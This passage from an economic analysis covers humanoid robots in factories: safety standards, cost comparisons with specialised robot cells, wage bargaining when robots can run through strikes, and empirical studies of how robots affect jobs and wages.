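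Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company's engineers learned this in stages. An early Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell if the two lost contact. Later versions carry the safety controller on board and make a category 1 stop, in which the robot halts under control before the power goes off. That makes an ordinary stop safe, but it doesn't protect against a motor failure or something knocking the robot over.

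Every humanoid that Agility has deployed works behind physical barriers. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, says in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the barriers are about waist high and that all humanoids currently have to work inside them. Boston Dynamics says Atlas needs no fence, but Hyundai will not start using it in its factories until 2028.

Digit 5 is supposed to end this by detecting people and keeping a safe distance from them, which Agility calls cooperative safety. Agility unveiled the robot in September 2026 (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026), and no customer has published results from it yet. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to work without fences within 18 months but thinks the safety standards are nowhere near ready.

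A safe robot may also need a fence because of what it is holding. Sanneman and colleagues toured an electronics factory where almost all the robots were cobots, and every cobot was behind Plexiglass because the parts had sharp edges. Sheet-metal panels like those at Spartanburg can have sharp edges too. Where people and robots share a space, the robots have to slow down, and the appliance maker called this "slow-motion robotics".

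### Where the standards stand

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots and the cells around them. According to Humanoid Liability, the 2025 edition includes the force and pressure limits for robots that work beside people, which used to be in a separate document, and refers to "collaborative applications" instead of cobots. The new term suits the Plexiglass case because an application includes the tool and the part as well as the arm.

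No published standard from ISO, the international standards body, fits a balancing robot in a factory. According to a proposal ISO considered for a new standard, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not apply in industry.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. In mid-2026 it was a committee draft, which national committees comment on before ISO puts a revised draft to a wider vote. Novanta, a components supplier in the working group, says the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests it will finish in mid-2028. Humanoid Liability estimates 2027. Part 1 covers only the robot. Part 2, which plant managers need most, will cover how to integrate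 it into a workplace.

A three-part US standard for industrial mobile robots was completed in September 2026 with a part on the duties of companies that use them, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026). The industry body behind the standard is preparing a separate report on balancing robots. China already has a national standard for humanoids, which Robot Today calls the only complete one in the world.

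These standards are voluntary, so a plant can legally use a humanoid before they are ready. But if it removes the barriers without a standard to follow, it has to make its own case that this is safe, and may have to defend that case after an accident. Making the case also takes engineering work, much more than a fixed arm behind a fence needs.

### Specialised and general machines

Parcel sorting is the best place to compare the speeds of humanoids and specialised robots, because both do nearly the same job there. Edwards (2026), in *Humanoids won’t scale on factory floors until costs drop*, puts the best humanoid demonstrations at around 1,000 picks an hour and specialised sorting robots at 1,300 to nearly 3,000. Edwards is the chief technology officer of Plus One Robotics, which sells parcel-handling robots that compete with humanoids.

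The number for humanoids is somewhat low. Figure's robots averaged about 1,270 packages an hour in their ten-hour race against an intern, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test*. Ticong (2026), in *China's Humanoid Robots Can Sort 1,200 Parcels an Hour*, reports a maximum of 1,200 an hour for RobotEra's humanoids at a China Post site in Guangzhou. Plus One's system made 19,784 picks in an eight-hour livestream, almost 2,500 an hour, according to Inbound Logistics (2026). Specialised machines may therefore be no faster than humanoids, and are at most a little more than twice as fast. But Figure needed three robots for each position, so each robot handled only about 420 packages an hour.

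Durability also favours specialised machines. Robot makers told Sanneman and colleagues that they design industrial arms to run for at least 16,000 hours, and that some last 80,000 hours, which is more than the 65,000 hours all of Agility's robots have worked combined.

Edwards mainly argues that an expensive humanoid pays off only if it works around the clock, and that a firm with enough work for that could get more output by spending the same money on a specialised machine. The figures for installed cells support this. The $600,000 cell in the worked example above was expensive. A $195,000 cell that did one worker's job on three shifts would cost less than the example's $28-an-hour humanoid on any job that lasted longer than about 20 months, even if the firm then scrapped the whole cell. For a $325,000 cell, the job would have to last about three years. Compared with a humanoid at Agility's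 purchase price, which came to about $41 an hour, the $195,000 cell would cost less after only a year.

A car model usually stays in production for longer than that, which weakens the case for humanoids at a station like Spartanburg's. Humanoids look better in a warehouse whose customers change often, or a plant that makes many products in turn. A luxury carmaker told Sanneman and colleagues that it is often cheaper to throw away all the robots from an old line than to reuse them, so a firm may get nothing back from its cells. All nine organisations wanted robots that were easier to move to new tasks.

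Small manufacturers have the shortest production runs and would gain the most from skipping integration. But many of them probably work a single shift, and on one shift the example's humanoid costs $63 an hour, compared with $45 for a worker. Humanoids would best suit firms with short runs and long operating hours, and there may not be many of those.

Humanoid makers also have a good argument for crowded old plants. Robot cells take up floor space, and two of the manufacturers that Sanneman and colleagues interviewed found it hard to add automation to a line that was already running. A humanoid standing in the worker's place would solve these problems, but not while it needs a barrier around it.

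### Wheels and mobile arms

A firm can also get some of the humanoid's flexibility without legs. A mobile manipulator, a robot arm on a driverless cart, can move between stations and stays upright when someone cuts its power. Humanoids on wheels, such as Hexagon's AEON, can also stay upright without power if the base is wide enough to stand without balancing. According to TechTonic Times, the analyst firm Gartner predicted in January 2026 that fewer than 20 companies would take humanoids beyond pilots, and argued that multifunction wheeled robots move faster and use less energy.

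Most factory floors are flat because forklifts and carts have to cross them, so wheels usually work. Legs are worth their cost mainly where a robot has to climb stairs or step over things, or where aisles are too narrow for a stable wheeled base.

Much of a humanoid's adaptability may come from software that can also control other robots. X Square Robot (2026) used a general AI model to control an ordinary six-axis arm, and says the arm sorted 1,816 parcels an hour from untidy piles during the company's own livestream. That rate is over 40 per cent higher than that of Figure's humanoids. If such models let fixed arms pick loose parts reliably, retrofits will need fewer racks and feeders, and humanoids will lose part of their advantage.

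### General Motors and Tesla

General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new and rebuilt plants in the 1980s, partly to catch up with Japanese rivals. Its showpiece plant at Hamtramck in Detroit opened in 1985 with about 260 robots and driverless carts that delivered parts. Newspapers reported that painting robots sprayed each other and that the line kept stopping while technicians looked for faults. Months later, the plant was building only about half as many cars an hour as GM had planned.

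Meanwhile, GM and Toyota were jointly running NUMMI, a plant in Fremont, California, with fairly ordinary equipment, Toyota's working methods and many workers from the closed GM plant there. Womack, Jones and Roos, in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), put NUMMI's assembly work at 19 hours a car in 1987, compared with 31 at GM's older plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. GM could have achieved much of the productivity it wanted from robots by organising work better.

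Tesla bought the Fremont plant in 2010 and later installed a highly automated line there for its Model 3. It had planned to build 5,000 of the cars a week by the end of 2017, but built only about 2,000 in the last week of March 2018. Elon Musk said Tesla had torn out a complicated network of conveyors that didn't work, called the excessive automation a mistake, and wrote that "humans are underrated". Tesla reached 5,000 in the last week of June, partly by adding an assembly line in a tent that relied much more on people.

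Problems with battery production, as well as automation, held Tesla back. Still, at $50,000 a car, a weekly shortfall of 3,000 cars delays $150 million of sales. Retrofit estimates based on the usual multiples of a robot's price do not account for losses on that scale.

GM and Tesla both did better with people and simpler processes than with more adaptable robots, so neither case is evidence for humanoids. However, a firm could introduce humanoids one station at a time, and if a station still suited a person, a worker could take over when the robot failed. GM's Hamtramck plant and Tesla's Model 3 line had far less of this backup.

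Keeping a station as it is also has a cost. A Tesla robot that placed fibreglass mats on battery packs kept failing. After trying to fix the robot and speed it up, Tesla tested cars without the mats, found no difference, and removed both the mats and the robot. If a humanoid had placed the mats reliably, Tesla would have kept paying for a step the car didn't need.

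## Bargaining theory when machines can work through a strike

The cost comparisons so far have treated wages as fixed, but robots can change them. Robots that could keep the plant running through a strike might lower wages without replacing anyone, and robots that replace some workers can raise the pay of those who stay.

### Dividing the surplus

A firm and its workers usually earn more together than they would apart. Economists call the difference the surplus and treat a wage negotiation as an argument over how to divide it. Each side's outside option is what it would get without an agreement. In the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, each side receives its outside option plus a share of the surplus:

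pay per worker = a + b × (Y − N × a − F) / N

Y is what the plant earns in a day before wages, N is the number of workers, a is what each of them could earn elsewhere, and F is what the firm would earn during a strike. The term in brackets is the surplus, and b is the workers' share of it, which is 0.5 if neither side has an advantage in negotiating.

Suppose a plant earns $1,000,000 a day before wages and has 1,000 workers who could each earn $200 a day elsewhere. These figures are invented and, for now, leave out the cost of any robots. A strike stops all production, so the firm's income during a strike, F, is zero and the surplus is $800,000 a day. Workers get half of that, or $400 each, on top of the $200 they could earn elsewhere, so pay is $600 a day.

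In the first case, the firm has robots that could keep 40 per cent of earnings flowing during a strike. The surplus falls to $400,000 and pay falls to $400, although all 1,000 people remain at work and the plant earns no more than before. In the second case, robots do 40 per cent of the work every day and 600 workers remain, but the line cannot run without them. The surplus rises to $880,000 because the plant needs fewer people, and the 600 workers share half of it. Their pay rises to about $933, but the other 400 jobs are gone.

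| Invented example, per day | Jobs | Firm's earnings in a strike | Surplus | Pay per worker | Left for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robots | 1,000 | $0 | $800,000 | $600 | $400,000 |
| Case one: robots could run 40% of the plant alone | 1,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400 | $600,000 |
| Case two: robots do 40% of the work but cannot run alone | 600 | $0 | $880,000 | $933 | $440,000 |
| Both: robots do 40% of the work and could run alone | 600 | $400,000 | $480,000 | $600 | $640,000 |

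Robots therefore raise the remaining workers' pay when they take over part of the daily work, because fewer people share the surplus, but lower it when they can run the plant alone, because a strike is less costly for the firm. In this example, robots that do both leave pay unchanged at $600. The remaining workers would earn less only if the robots alone could maintain more than 40 per cent of earnings during a strike.

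Whether robots can run alone depends partly on the layout of the plant. If a firm with several parallel lines put robots at 40 per cent of the stations on every line, a strike would still stop every line. If it instead used the same robots to automate 40 per cent of the lines completely, those lines could run through a strike. A manager who wanted a stronger position in wage talks would choose the second layout even if it cost somewhat more. Robots that work through the night could also build up a stock of finished goods before a contract expires, which would let the firm keep some earnings for a while during a strike.

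In case two, 600 workers gain $333 a day each and 400 lose $400. If everyone knows who will stay, for instance because the firm dismisses the newest workers first, most union members would gain from accepting the robots. If nobody knows, each worker faces a 40 per cent chance of losing the job, and the average gain is only $40 a day.

Strikers may not be able to earn $200 elsewhere during a dispute. If they had only $50 a day in strike pay, the formula would give pay of $525 instead of $600 in the plant without robots. A larger strike fund therefore lets a union recover some of the pay its members lose when the firm acquires robots.

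The Nash formula also assumes that both sides know all these figures, in which case they would settle at once and never strike. Strikes do happen, often because each side misjudges how long the other can hold out, so the formula is better at predicting which way pay moves than its level. If two groups of plants automated the same share of their work, but only one group could run without its staff, pay should develop differently in the two. Finding no difference would count heavily against the formula, because the outside option would matter less than the theory requires.

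### Small groups and tasks that must all succeed

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Marshall gave four conditions under which a trade could raise its pay without losing much work. The employer has no good substitute for the trade, customers will pay more rather than go without the product, the trade's wages are a small part of total cost, and the suppliers of everything else will accept less rather than withdraw. Marshall's example was plasterers, whose wages are so small a part of the cost of a house that even a 50 per cent rise would hardly reduce building. If bricklayers cannot easily find other work, they may accept lower pay, which leaves more for the plasterers. Marshall's conditions are now called the laws of derived demand because, as St John explains in *Elasticity of Demand for Factor Inputs* (2025), the demand for labour derives from the demand for what it produces.

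A highly automated plant could leave a few people in the plasterers' position. If only ten workers remained in the example and could still stop everything, the formula would give each of them about $50,000 a day. Rather than pay that, a plant would train other people, or bring in contractors within days. Marshall also thought substitution would limit what any one trade could demand.

John Hicks later corrected the third condition: a small share of cost protects a group only if customers can switch away from the product more easily than the firm can replace the group. Humanoids might turn a group's small size into a disadvantage. If a robot could learn a station's work in less than a day, as Boston Dynamics promises for Atlas, a firm could cheaply replace a handful of stubborn workers, and the fewer there were, the less it would cost.

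The stations on a line also depend on each other for quality. In Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), each task has a quality q, the share of the product's full value that is expected to survive it, and the qualities multiply. If people do ten tasks at a q of 0.99, the product keeps about 90 per cent of its value. If robots with a q of 0.90 take over four of those tasks, it keeps only 62 per cent, so the work at the other six stations is worth about a third less. With near-perfect robots, that work would be worth slightly more than before.

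Kremer also shows that mistakes cost more late in a process, because they destroy a part that already contains more work, and that firms should therefore put their most reliable workers at the end. By this logic, a plant should try an unreliable humanoid early in production, where a mistake spoils only a piece of sheet metal.

In the version by Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, one worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker spends more time on the rest and does them better. Suppose the job has n tasks, the worker originally does each at quality q, and a machine takes over k of them and leaves m. The equations that Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out imply that output rises if the machine's quality is above

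q × (m/n)^(m/k)

Even a fairly poor machine can raise output, and with it the worker's pay, provided the worker's extra time improves the remaining tasks. If the machine takes over two tasks out of five, it has to do them more than about 46 per cent as well as the worker did.

Imas argues that jobs with few tasks, such as warehouse picking, packing and sorting, are the most exposed to automation, because the firm saves the whole wage when it automates the last task. A person who only loads panels has no other tasks to improve when a robot takes over the loading. An assembler who also inspects parts, clears jams and adjusts fixtures is more likely to gain from automation, though there may still be fewer assemblers unless lower prices bring in enough new customers.

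Both theories can explain a pay rise for the people who work beside robots. Kremer, and Gans and Goldfarb, attribute it to what each worker produces, and Kremer assumes that firms compete for workers and nobody bargains. The Nash formula attributes it to the workers' collective power to stop the plant. An equal rise in similar plants with and without unions would support the O-ring explanation, while a rise only in the unionised plants would support the bargaining explanation. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* involves both. Once a firm could credibly automate the whole job, the worker's contribution may still be growing, but the firm's outside option also improves, so the effect on the wage is hard to predict.

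### Hold-up

Adding the cost of the robots changes what the firm in the example would choose. In case two the firm's income rises by $40,000 a day, or $100 for each job replaced. Once the firm has bought the robots, that money is spent whether or not anyone strikes, so the firm bears the whole cost while the remaining workers get half of the saving. Suppose the robots cost $150 a day for each job they replace. The replaced workers could earn $200 elsewhere, so the robots would raise total income, but the firm would lose money on them and would not buy them.

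A firm that buys equipment before future wages are settled faces a hold-up problem: once it has sunk the money, workers can claim part of the return. Roberts, an economist at the University of Nottingham, explains that after the firm has paid for its equipment, workers no longer share in the cost by accepting lower wages. Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, modelled a firm and a union that cannot commit to a future wage. If the union has any power, investment is lower than with binding contracts. The firm behaves as if equipment cost more than its price, and the gap grows with the union's power and with the part of the price that the firm could not recover by selling the equipment. Beyond a certain level, more power leaves the union itself worse off.

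If the two sides split the surplus equally, the firm treats a machine as costing its price plus whatever it could not recover. A $600,000 work cell from which the firm could recover $200,000 would count as costing $1,000,000. A $150,000 humanoid that the firm could sell for $100,000, or move to another plant where it was worth that much, would count as costing $200,000. Hold-up therefore adds two thirds to the cost of the cell but only one third to the cost of the humanoid. A firm that expects hard bargaining has a reason to prefer machines it can sell or move, in addition to the possibility that its car models will change. If the firm rents the robot and can stop paying during a strike, the rent comes out of the surplus before the two sides divide it. The firm would then accept any robot that costs less than the $200 a day the replaced worker could earn.

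The incentive reverses when the firm can replace every worker. Replacing the first 400 gains it $100 a day per job, but replacing the remaining 600 would save their whole pay of $933 a day each. The firm would be willing to pay up to that amount per job for robots, even though the workers they replace could earn only $200 a day elsewhere. Strong unions may therefore deter a firm from buying a few robots but encourage it to automate the whole plant, leaving no one to bargain with. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may adopt automation in bundles, but for a different reason, which is that automating one task changes the value of automating the others.

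Grout's result depends on both sides being free to reopen the wage. A collective agreement that fixed pay for the life of the equipment would remove the problem, and a three-year agreement would protect the returns from those three years. A union that expects to deal with the same firm for decades may also limit its wage demands, because it wants the firm to keep investing. *Is investment always lower, if it precedes the wage bargain?* offers a further objection. If workers can choose between firms before they bargain but cannot tell which firms are the most productive, a firm may buy extra equipment to attract them, and this can outweigh the hold-up effect.

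Hold-up theory predicts that firms with strong unions will invest less than similar firms without them, especially in equipment with little resale value. Genz (2025) reports that Dutch firms with their own collective agreement spend more on automation than firms without one, which fits the incentive to replace expensive labour better than it fits hold-up.

### Threats that nobody carries out

In case one, the firm could leave the robots in a shed all year and still pay each worker $200 a day less. It would therefore spend up to $200,000 a day to have them there, even though that money would add nothing to output.

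Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, tested whether the threat of automation lowers wages, using American survey data on pay and an index of how easily firms could automate each occupation. Wages were lower where the threat was greater, even where firms had not adopted the technology, and the effect was stronger where more workers belonged to unions. Workers in threatened occupations also gained smaller raises from experience. The union result fits the Nash formula, because workers who receive more of the surplus lose more when it shrinks. An index of this kind may also reflect other factors, such as falling demand for routine work, which are difficult to separate from bargaining.

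Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, found the opposite pattern in Germany. Exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over routine workers in areas of East Germany with weaker unions. Strong unions may have more to lose from the threat of automation but also be better able to resist it, and which effect is larger could differ between countries. Arnoud also looks at pay, while Byambasuren looks at the gap between pay and the value of what workers produce.

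Leduc and Liu (2023), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, built the threat of automation into a model of the whole American economy in which firms and workers split the surplus equally. A firm with an unfilled job can either hire a worker or, if the cost is low enough, automate the position. The unfilled job is therefore worth something to the firm, which gives it more bargaining power with applicants. The threat grows in a boom, when workers would otherwise win larger raises. Leduc and Liu fitted the model to American data for 1985 to 2018 and estimated that firms automate about one unfilled job in ten each quarter. If that probability did not vary with the business cycle, the number of vacancies per unemployed worker would fluctuate 31 per cent less.

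The direction of the wage effect is less certain than the mechanism suggests. Firms create more vacancies because an empty position has become more valuable, and this makes it easier for workers to find another job. Leduc and Liu tested the model on American industries, using the falling price of computers and an estimate of how many of each industry's tasks machines could do. In the more exposed industries, cheaper computers went with more vacancies, lower unemployment and slightly lower real wages. A 1 per cent rise in their measure of the automation threat lowered wages by 0.002 per cent in the same quarter, which would build up to about 0.1 per cent over time. The estimate is only weakly significant, and computer prices are a distant proxy for factory robot prices.

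All these models assume that the threat is believable. A slow humanoid behind a barrier gives a plant manager little to threaten with today. But a union negotiating a contract for the next several years has to consider what robots will be able to do by the time it ends. The Hyundai strike took place well before Atlas was due to start work in the company's factories. If wages in exposed jobs fell only when firms installed robots, and not when robots became cheaper and more capable, the threat theory would be wrong and ordinary displacement would explain the data.

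By contrast, *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) predicts higher pay. In its model, people value their work less once a machine could credibly do it, so employers have to pay them more to do it. If wages adjust only partly, workers bear some of the loss. A developer may profit from demonstrating its machine publicly before selling it, because the demonstration makes human labour a weaker alternative to the machine. Livestreams of humanoids sorting packages could have this effect, though nobody has measured it.

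### Automating jobs that pay more than they must

A rent is pay above what is needed to keep a worker in a job. Union contracts, licensing rules and employers who pay extra to discourage slacking can all create rents. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) shows that firms have a stronger reason to automate a job with a high rent than an equally difficult job without one, because they compare the robot's cost with the full wage, including the rent.

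Suppose the firm in the example could replace a worker who is paid $600 a day with a robot that costs $400 a day. The firm would save $200 a day, but the worker would move to a job that pays $200 and lose $400. Together they would be $200 a day worse off, because the robot costs $400 and the worker it frees produces only $200 worth of work elsewhere.

High pay alone does not make automation wasteful. Acemoglu and Restrepo's definition of rents excludes pay for scarce skills and extra pay that only makes up for danger or unpleasant hours. A night premium that only compensates people for lost sleep and evenings is therefore not a rent, and a firm that replaces night workers to save it makes a real gain. Most makers of humanoids promise savings on both night premiums and union wages, but only the savings on night premiums are clearly a gain to the economy as well as to the firm.

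In the simplest form of their model, without knock-on effects between groups of workers, the change in productivity is proportional to

m × s − (m − 1)

Here m is the average rent in the automated jobs relative to the rest of the group, and s is the share of cost that automation saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 1.35 for m and 0.30 for s in their estimates. The gain is 0.405 and the loss from destroyed rents is 0.35, so the loss cancels about 86 per cent of the gain.

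Acemoglu and Restrepo applied their full model to 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, age, sex, ethnicity and birthplace, between 1980 and 2016. Automation explained 52 per cent of the growth in wage inequality between the groups, and 10 of those 52 percentage points came from lost rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere. The cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3 per cent over the period, but the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60 to 90 per cent of that gain.

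Rents cannot be observed directly, but they should affect how automation changes pay within each group of workers. The lowest-paid members presumably earn no rents, so their wages should fall only because demand for the whole group falls. Higher-paid members should lose more, because automation takes the jobs that paid a premium. The data show this pattern. Where automation took an extra 10 per cent of a group's tasks, wages fell by about 16 per cent in the lower part of the group and by 25 to 30 per cent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top they fell by no more than at the bottom, probably because machines still couldn't do some of the best-paid jobs. Exposed groups also moved out of industries and occupations where people seldom quit and where those who lose their jobs take large pay cuts. Both are signs of rents.

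The figures cover software and specialised machinery as well as robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo also assume that machines replaced only routine tasks, and use the fall in labour's share of each industry's income to infer how many. It would undermine the theory to find that automated jobs paid no higher a premium than similar jobs that people kept, or that wages fell evenly within each group.

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat rents as fixed, whereas in Arnoud's and Leduc and Liu's work the threat of automation reduces pay and the job may survive. A union that could bargain over the number of jobs as well as the wage would have good reason to accept lower pay to keep jobs. At $300 a day, the worker in the example would earn more than the alternative job pays and would cost the firm less than the $400 robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that such bargaining would prevent the waste. *Automation and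 occupational wage trends*, published by the OECD, suggests that the trade between pay and jobs is hard to avoid, since wider union coverage supports pay in jobs that machines can do, but increasingly at the expense of the number of those jobs.

### Are robots non-union workers?

A robot cannot strike or join a union, so "non-union worker" is accurate for the machine itself. But people have to repair it, update its software and bring it parts, and in case one the firm earns $400,000 a day during a strike only if those people keep working.

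Technicians are the clearest example. At the pace and availability in the earlier cost example, almost 800 humanoids would be needed to do the work of 400 people. One technician for every ten robots makes about 80 technicians. If they walked out with everyone else and the robots soon stopped, pay in the example would return from $400 to about $600. Organising those 80 people would be worth some $200,000 a day to the other workers. In an extended version of Leduc and Liu's model, the wages of the skilled staff who run the machines rise in a boom, which makes automation more expensive and weakens the threat to other workers. Marshall's conditions suggest that technicians could do well, because they are few and a stopped line costs far more than their pay. They would do less well if the firm could call in replacements from the robots' maker.

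The maker has leverage too, because the robots depend on its software and maintenance. If a maker could switch off the robots in case two and stop the line, three parties would divide the $880,000 surplus. With equal shares, the workers' pay would be $689 instead of $933, and the firm would keep about $293,000, which is less than the $400,000 it had before it bought any robots. The hold-up problem would then come from the maker. A contract that fixes the fees prevents this until it expires. A plant can also protect itself by using several suppliers, as GXO does, or by keeping its stations usable by people. Humanoids make the second option easier than work cells do, but it works only if the plant still has people who know the job.

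Remote operators would have the weakest position of these groups. If a person steers each robot, the plant depends on that person as much as it did on the worker at the station, and operators could stop the plant by logging off together. But a firm that can hire operators in any country with a good internet connection can replace them more easily than workers who have to live near the plant. Their leverage would depend on how long it takes to train a new operator and on whether the robot's maker lets the plant use operators other than the maker's own.

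## Studies of earlier robots, jobs and wages

Firms have used robot arms for decades, so economists can study how jobs and pay changed where the arms were installed. They disagree about the size of the effect and sometimes its direction. Much of the disagreement comes from whether they compared regions, industries or firms.

### How the studies work

Most regional and industry studies rely on data from the International Federation of Robotics, which surveys robot suppliers every year and estimates how many robots each industry in each country has. The federation counts a machine as an industrial robot if it runs without an operator and can be reprogrammed for several manual tasks. Welding arms fit this definition, as would a humanoid that loads panels, but conveyor belts do not.

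These counts do not show where in a country the robots are, so researchers estimate that from each region's mix of industries:

exposure of a region = sum over all industries of (industry's share of the region's jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

The German car industry added more than 100 robots per thousand workers between 1994 and 2014, so a district with a fifth of its workers in car plants would have an exposure of more than 20 robots per thousand workers from that industry alone. Researchers then check whether jobs and pay grew more slowly in districts with high exposure, after allowing for differences in age, education and competition from Chinese imports.

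A link between robots and lost jobs could have another cause. Higher union wages might lead American carmakers to buy robots, or a recession in Detroit might cut both jobs and robot purchases. Acemoglu and Restrepo (*Robots and Jobs*, 2020) therefore predicted American exposure to robots from the robots that the same industries installed in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. A recession in Detroit has little effect on what a Swedish factory buys, so a pattern shared by both places more likely reflects better robots. The method fails if something else affected the same industry in all these countries, such as a worldwide slump in car sales.

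Regional comparisons also show only whether regions more exposed to robots did worse than others. If robots make cars cheaper for everyone, every region gains, and the comparison does not measure that gain. Estimating the national effect from regional results requires a model with assumptions that researchers cannot test with the data.

Other researchers compare firms that bought robots with similar firms that did not, following both over time. This method uses actual purchases instead of predicted ones. But a firm that wins a large order may buy robots and hire people because of it, which makes the robots appear to have created the jobs. Rivals are also a poor comparison group if the robot user has taken their customers, because the gap then includes the rivals' losses as well as the robot user's gains.

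### Regions and countries

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. American industry had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s and 1.4 in the late 2000s. Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with other zones. The fall in employment was about six jobs per robot. Manufacturing accounted for little more than a third of the lost jobs. Most of the rest were in construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend.

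The national loss is smaller, at 3.3 jobs per robot or about 400,000 in all, because other regions gain from cheaper goods and higher profits. This figure is much less certain than the local one because it depends on several assumptions, including that a robot cuts costs by 30 per cent and does the work of three people.

The main worry about the local estimate is the car industry, whose share of local jobs explains 67 per cent of the variation in exposure between zones. If American car towns were declining anyway, the estimate could include losses that robots did not cause. Acemoglu and Restrepo found, however, that robots in other industries had a similar effect, that leaving out Detroit changed little, and that the most exposed zones had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990. With data up to 2014, the estimated job loss is about 40 per cent smaller and the estimated pay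 loss about 40 per cent larger, perhaps because lower wages brought some of the jobs back.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. Each additional robot was associated with 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and two more service jobs, so total employment hardly changed. Most of the new jobs were in services sold to other firms, such as IT, cleaning and security.

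The German estimates are imprecise. Regions with similar industries tend to suffer the same shocks, and once Dauth and colleagues allow for this in the version with all their controls, neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain in services is clearly different from zero. The total is uncertain by about two jobs per robot in either direction, which still rules out a local loss of six jobs per robot. The gain in services came mainly from robots in car plants. Germany exports many of its cars, so some of the jobs it gained may have been lost in carmakers' towns abroad, which a study of German regions would not cover.

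Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimate that robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 5 per cent over the whole period. Total employment did not fall significantly, but the low-skilled share of it did. In an earlier version, they also reported some evidence that middle-skilled workers lost hours.

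Their productivity result has not held up well. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2024), in *Robots at work?*, found that it comes partly from comparing factories with industries that hardly use robots. When they compared only industries that do, the effect on labour productivity halved. Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, pooled more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and found at best a small boost, and strong evidence that positive results are more likely to be published. This matters for jobs because cheaper output is supposed to create new demand for workers, and if robots replace people without making goods much cheaper, little offsets the jobs lost.

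Japan is the most favourable case. In *Robots and Employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022) studied the years 1978 to 2017 using robot prices, which fell at different speeds for different applications. Industries whose robots became cheaper bought more of them and also employed more people, because they produced more. According to the American think tank ITIF (2021), a 2020 version of the study found that a 1 per cent rise in robots due to lower prices went with 0.28 per cent more employment. The research institute RIETI calls Japan's experience peculiar, because the country adopted robots very early and makes its own. A country that imports its robots may get cheaper production without the jobs in robot factories.

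The findings for China look closer to those for the United States. Giuntella, Lu and Wang, in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, found that a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to robots cut Chinese workers' employment by 7.5 per cent and their hourly earnings by 9 per cent, while those who kept their jobs worked longer hours.

Two analyses from 2025 pool the results of many such studies. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025), in *Robots vs. workers*, covered 644 employment estimates and found a minimal effect overall, with worse outcomes in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled jobs. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2025), in *Robots and wages*, collected 2,468 estimates from 55 papers and found an average wage effect close to zero. They also found that researchers studying the United States tend to select negative results, so actual losses there may be smaller than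 the published estimates. Acemoglu et al. (2025) nonetheless describe negative effects as the typical finding of industry-level work.

An average effect near zero offers little reassurance about a particular assembly plant, because it combines American losses with Japanese gains, and shop-floor jobs with office jobs. For a unionised car plant in the American Midwest, the estimates for American manufacturing are a better guide than the world average, even if they are somewhat too high.

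### Adopting firms and their competitors

Firms that install robots usually grow. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) examined 55,390 French manufacturers, of which only 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters were large and employed a fifth of the sector's workers. Their hours worked rose by 10.9 per cent and wages rose modestly, according to MIT News. Yet a rise of 20 percentage points in robot use was associated with a 3.2 per cent fall in employment across the industry.

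Both figures can be right only if other firms lost many jobs. If adopters employ a fifth of an industry's workers and grow by 10.9 per cent, they add about 2.2 per cent to its jobs, so the total can fall by 3.2 per cent only if the remaining firms shrink by about 6.7 per cent. If the 10.9 per cent is instead the difference in growth between adopters and other firms, the adopters grew by about 5.5 per cent and the others shrank by about 5.4 per cent.

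Managers who say that their robots created jobs may therefore be right about their own plant. The losses fall on a competitor without robots, perhaps in another town, and on the shops near it. A regional study can find a loss where a firm study finds a gain because it includes these losses if they occur in exposed places. The adopter's extra jobs may also involve different work, since production workers became a smaller share of staff at the French firms that adopted robots.

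Koch and colleagues found the same pattern in Spain. Output at firms that adopted robots rose by 20 to 25 per cent within four years, and these firms created jobs on balance. *Robots and firms*, the researchers' summary on VoxEU, reports that firms without robots lose 10 per cent of their jobs when robot users' share of an industry's sales rises from zero to a half. If the two groups employed equal numbers, the robot users would have to expand their staff by 10 per cent to offset the loss.

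*Robots and Work* covers American plants from 2010 to 2022, a later period than the regional studies. Employment rose by 15 per cent at plants that adopted robots, compared with plants in the same industry and labour market that did not. Plants without robots lost jobs, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out across each industry. This result is milder than Acemoglu and Restrepo's, but it excludes job losses in local shops and services, which made up most of the losses they found.

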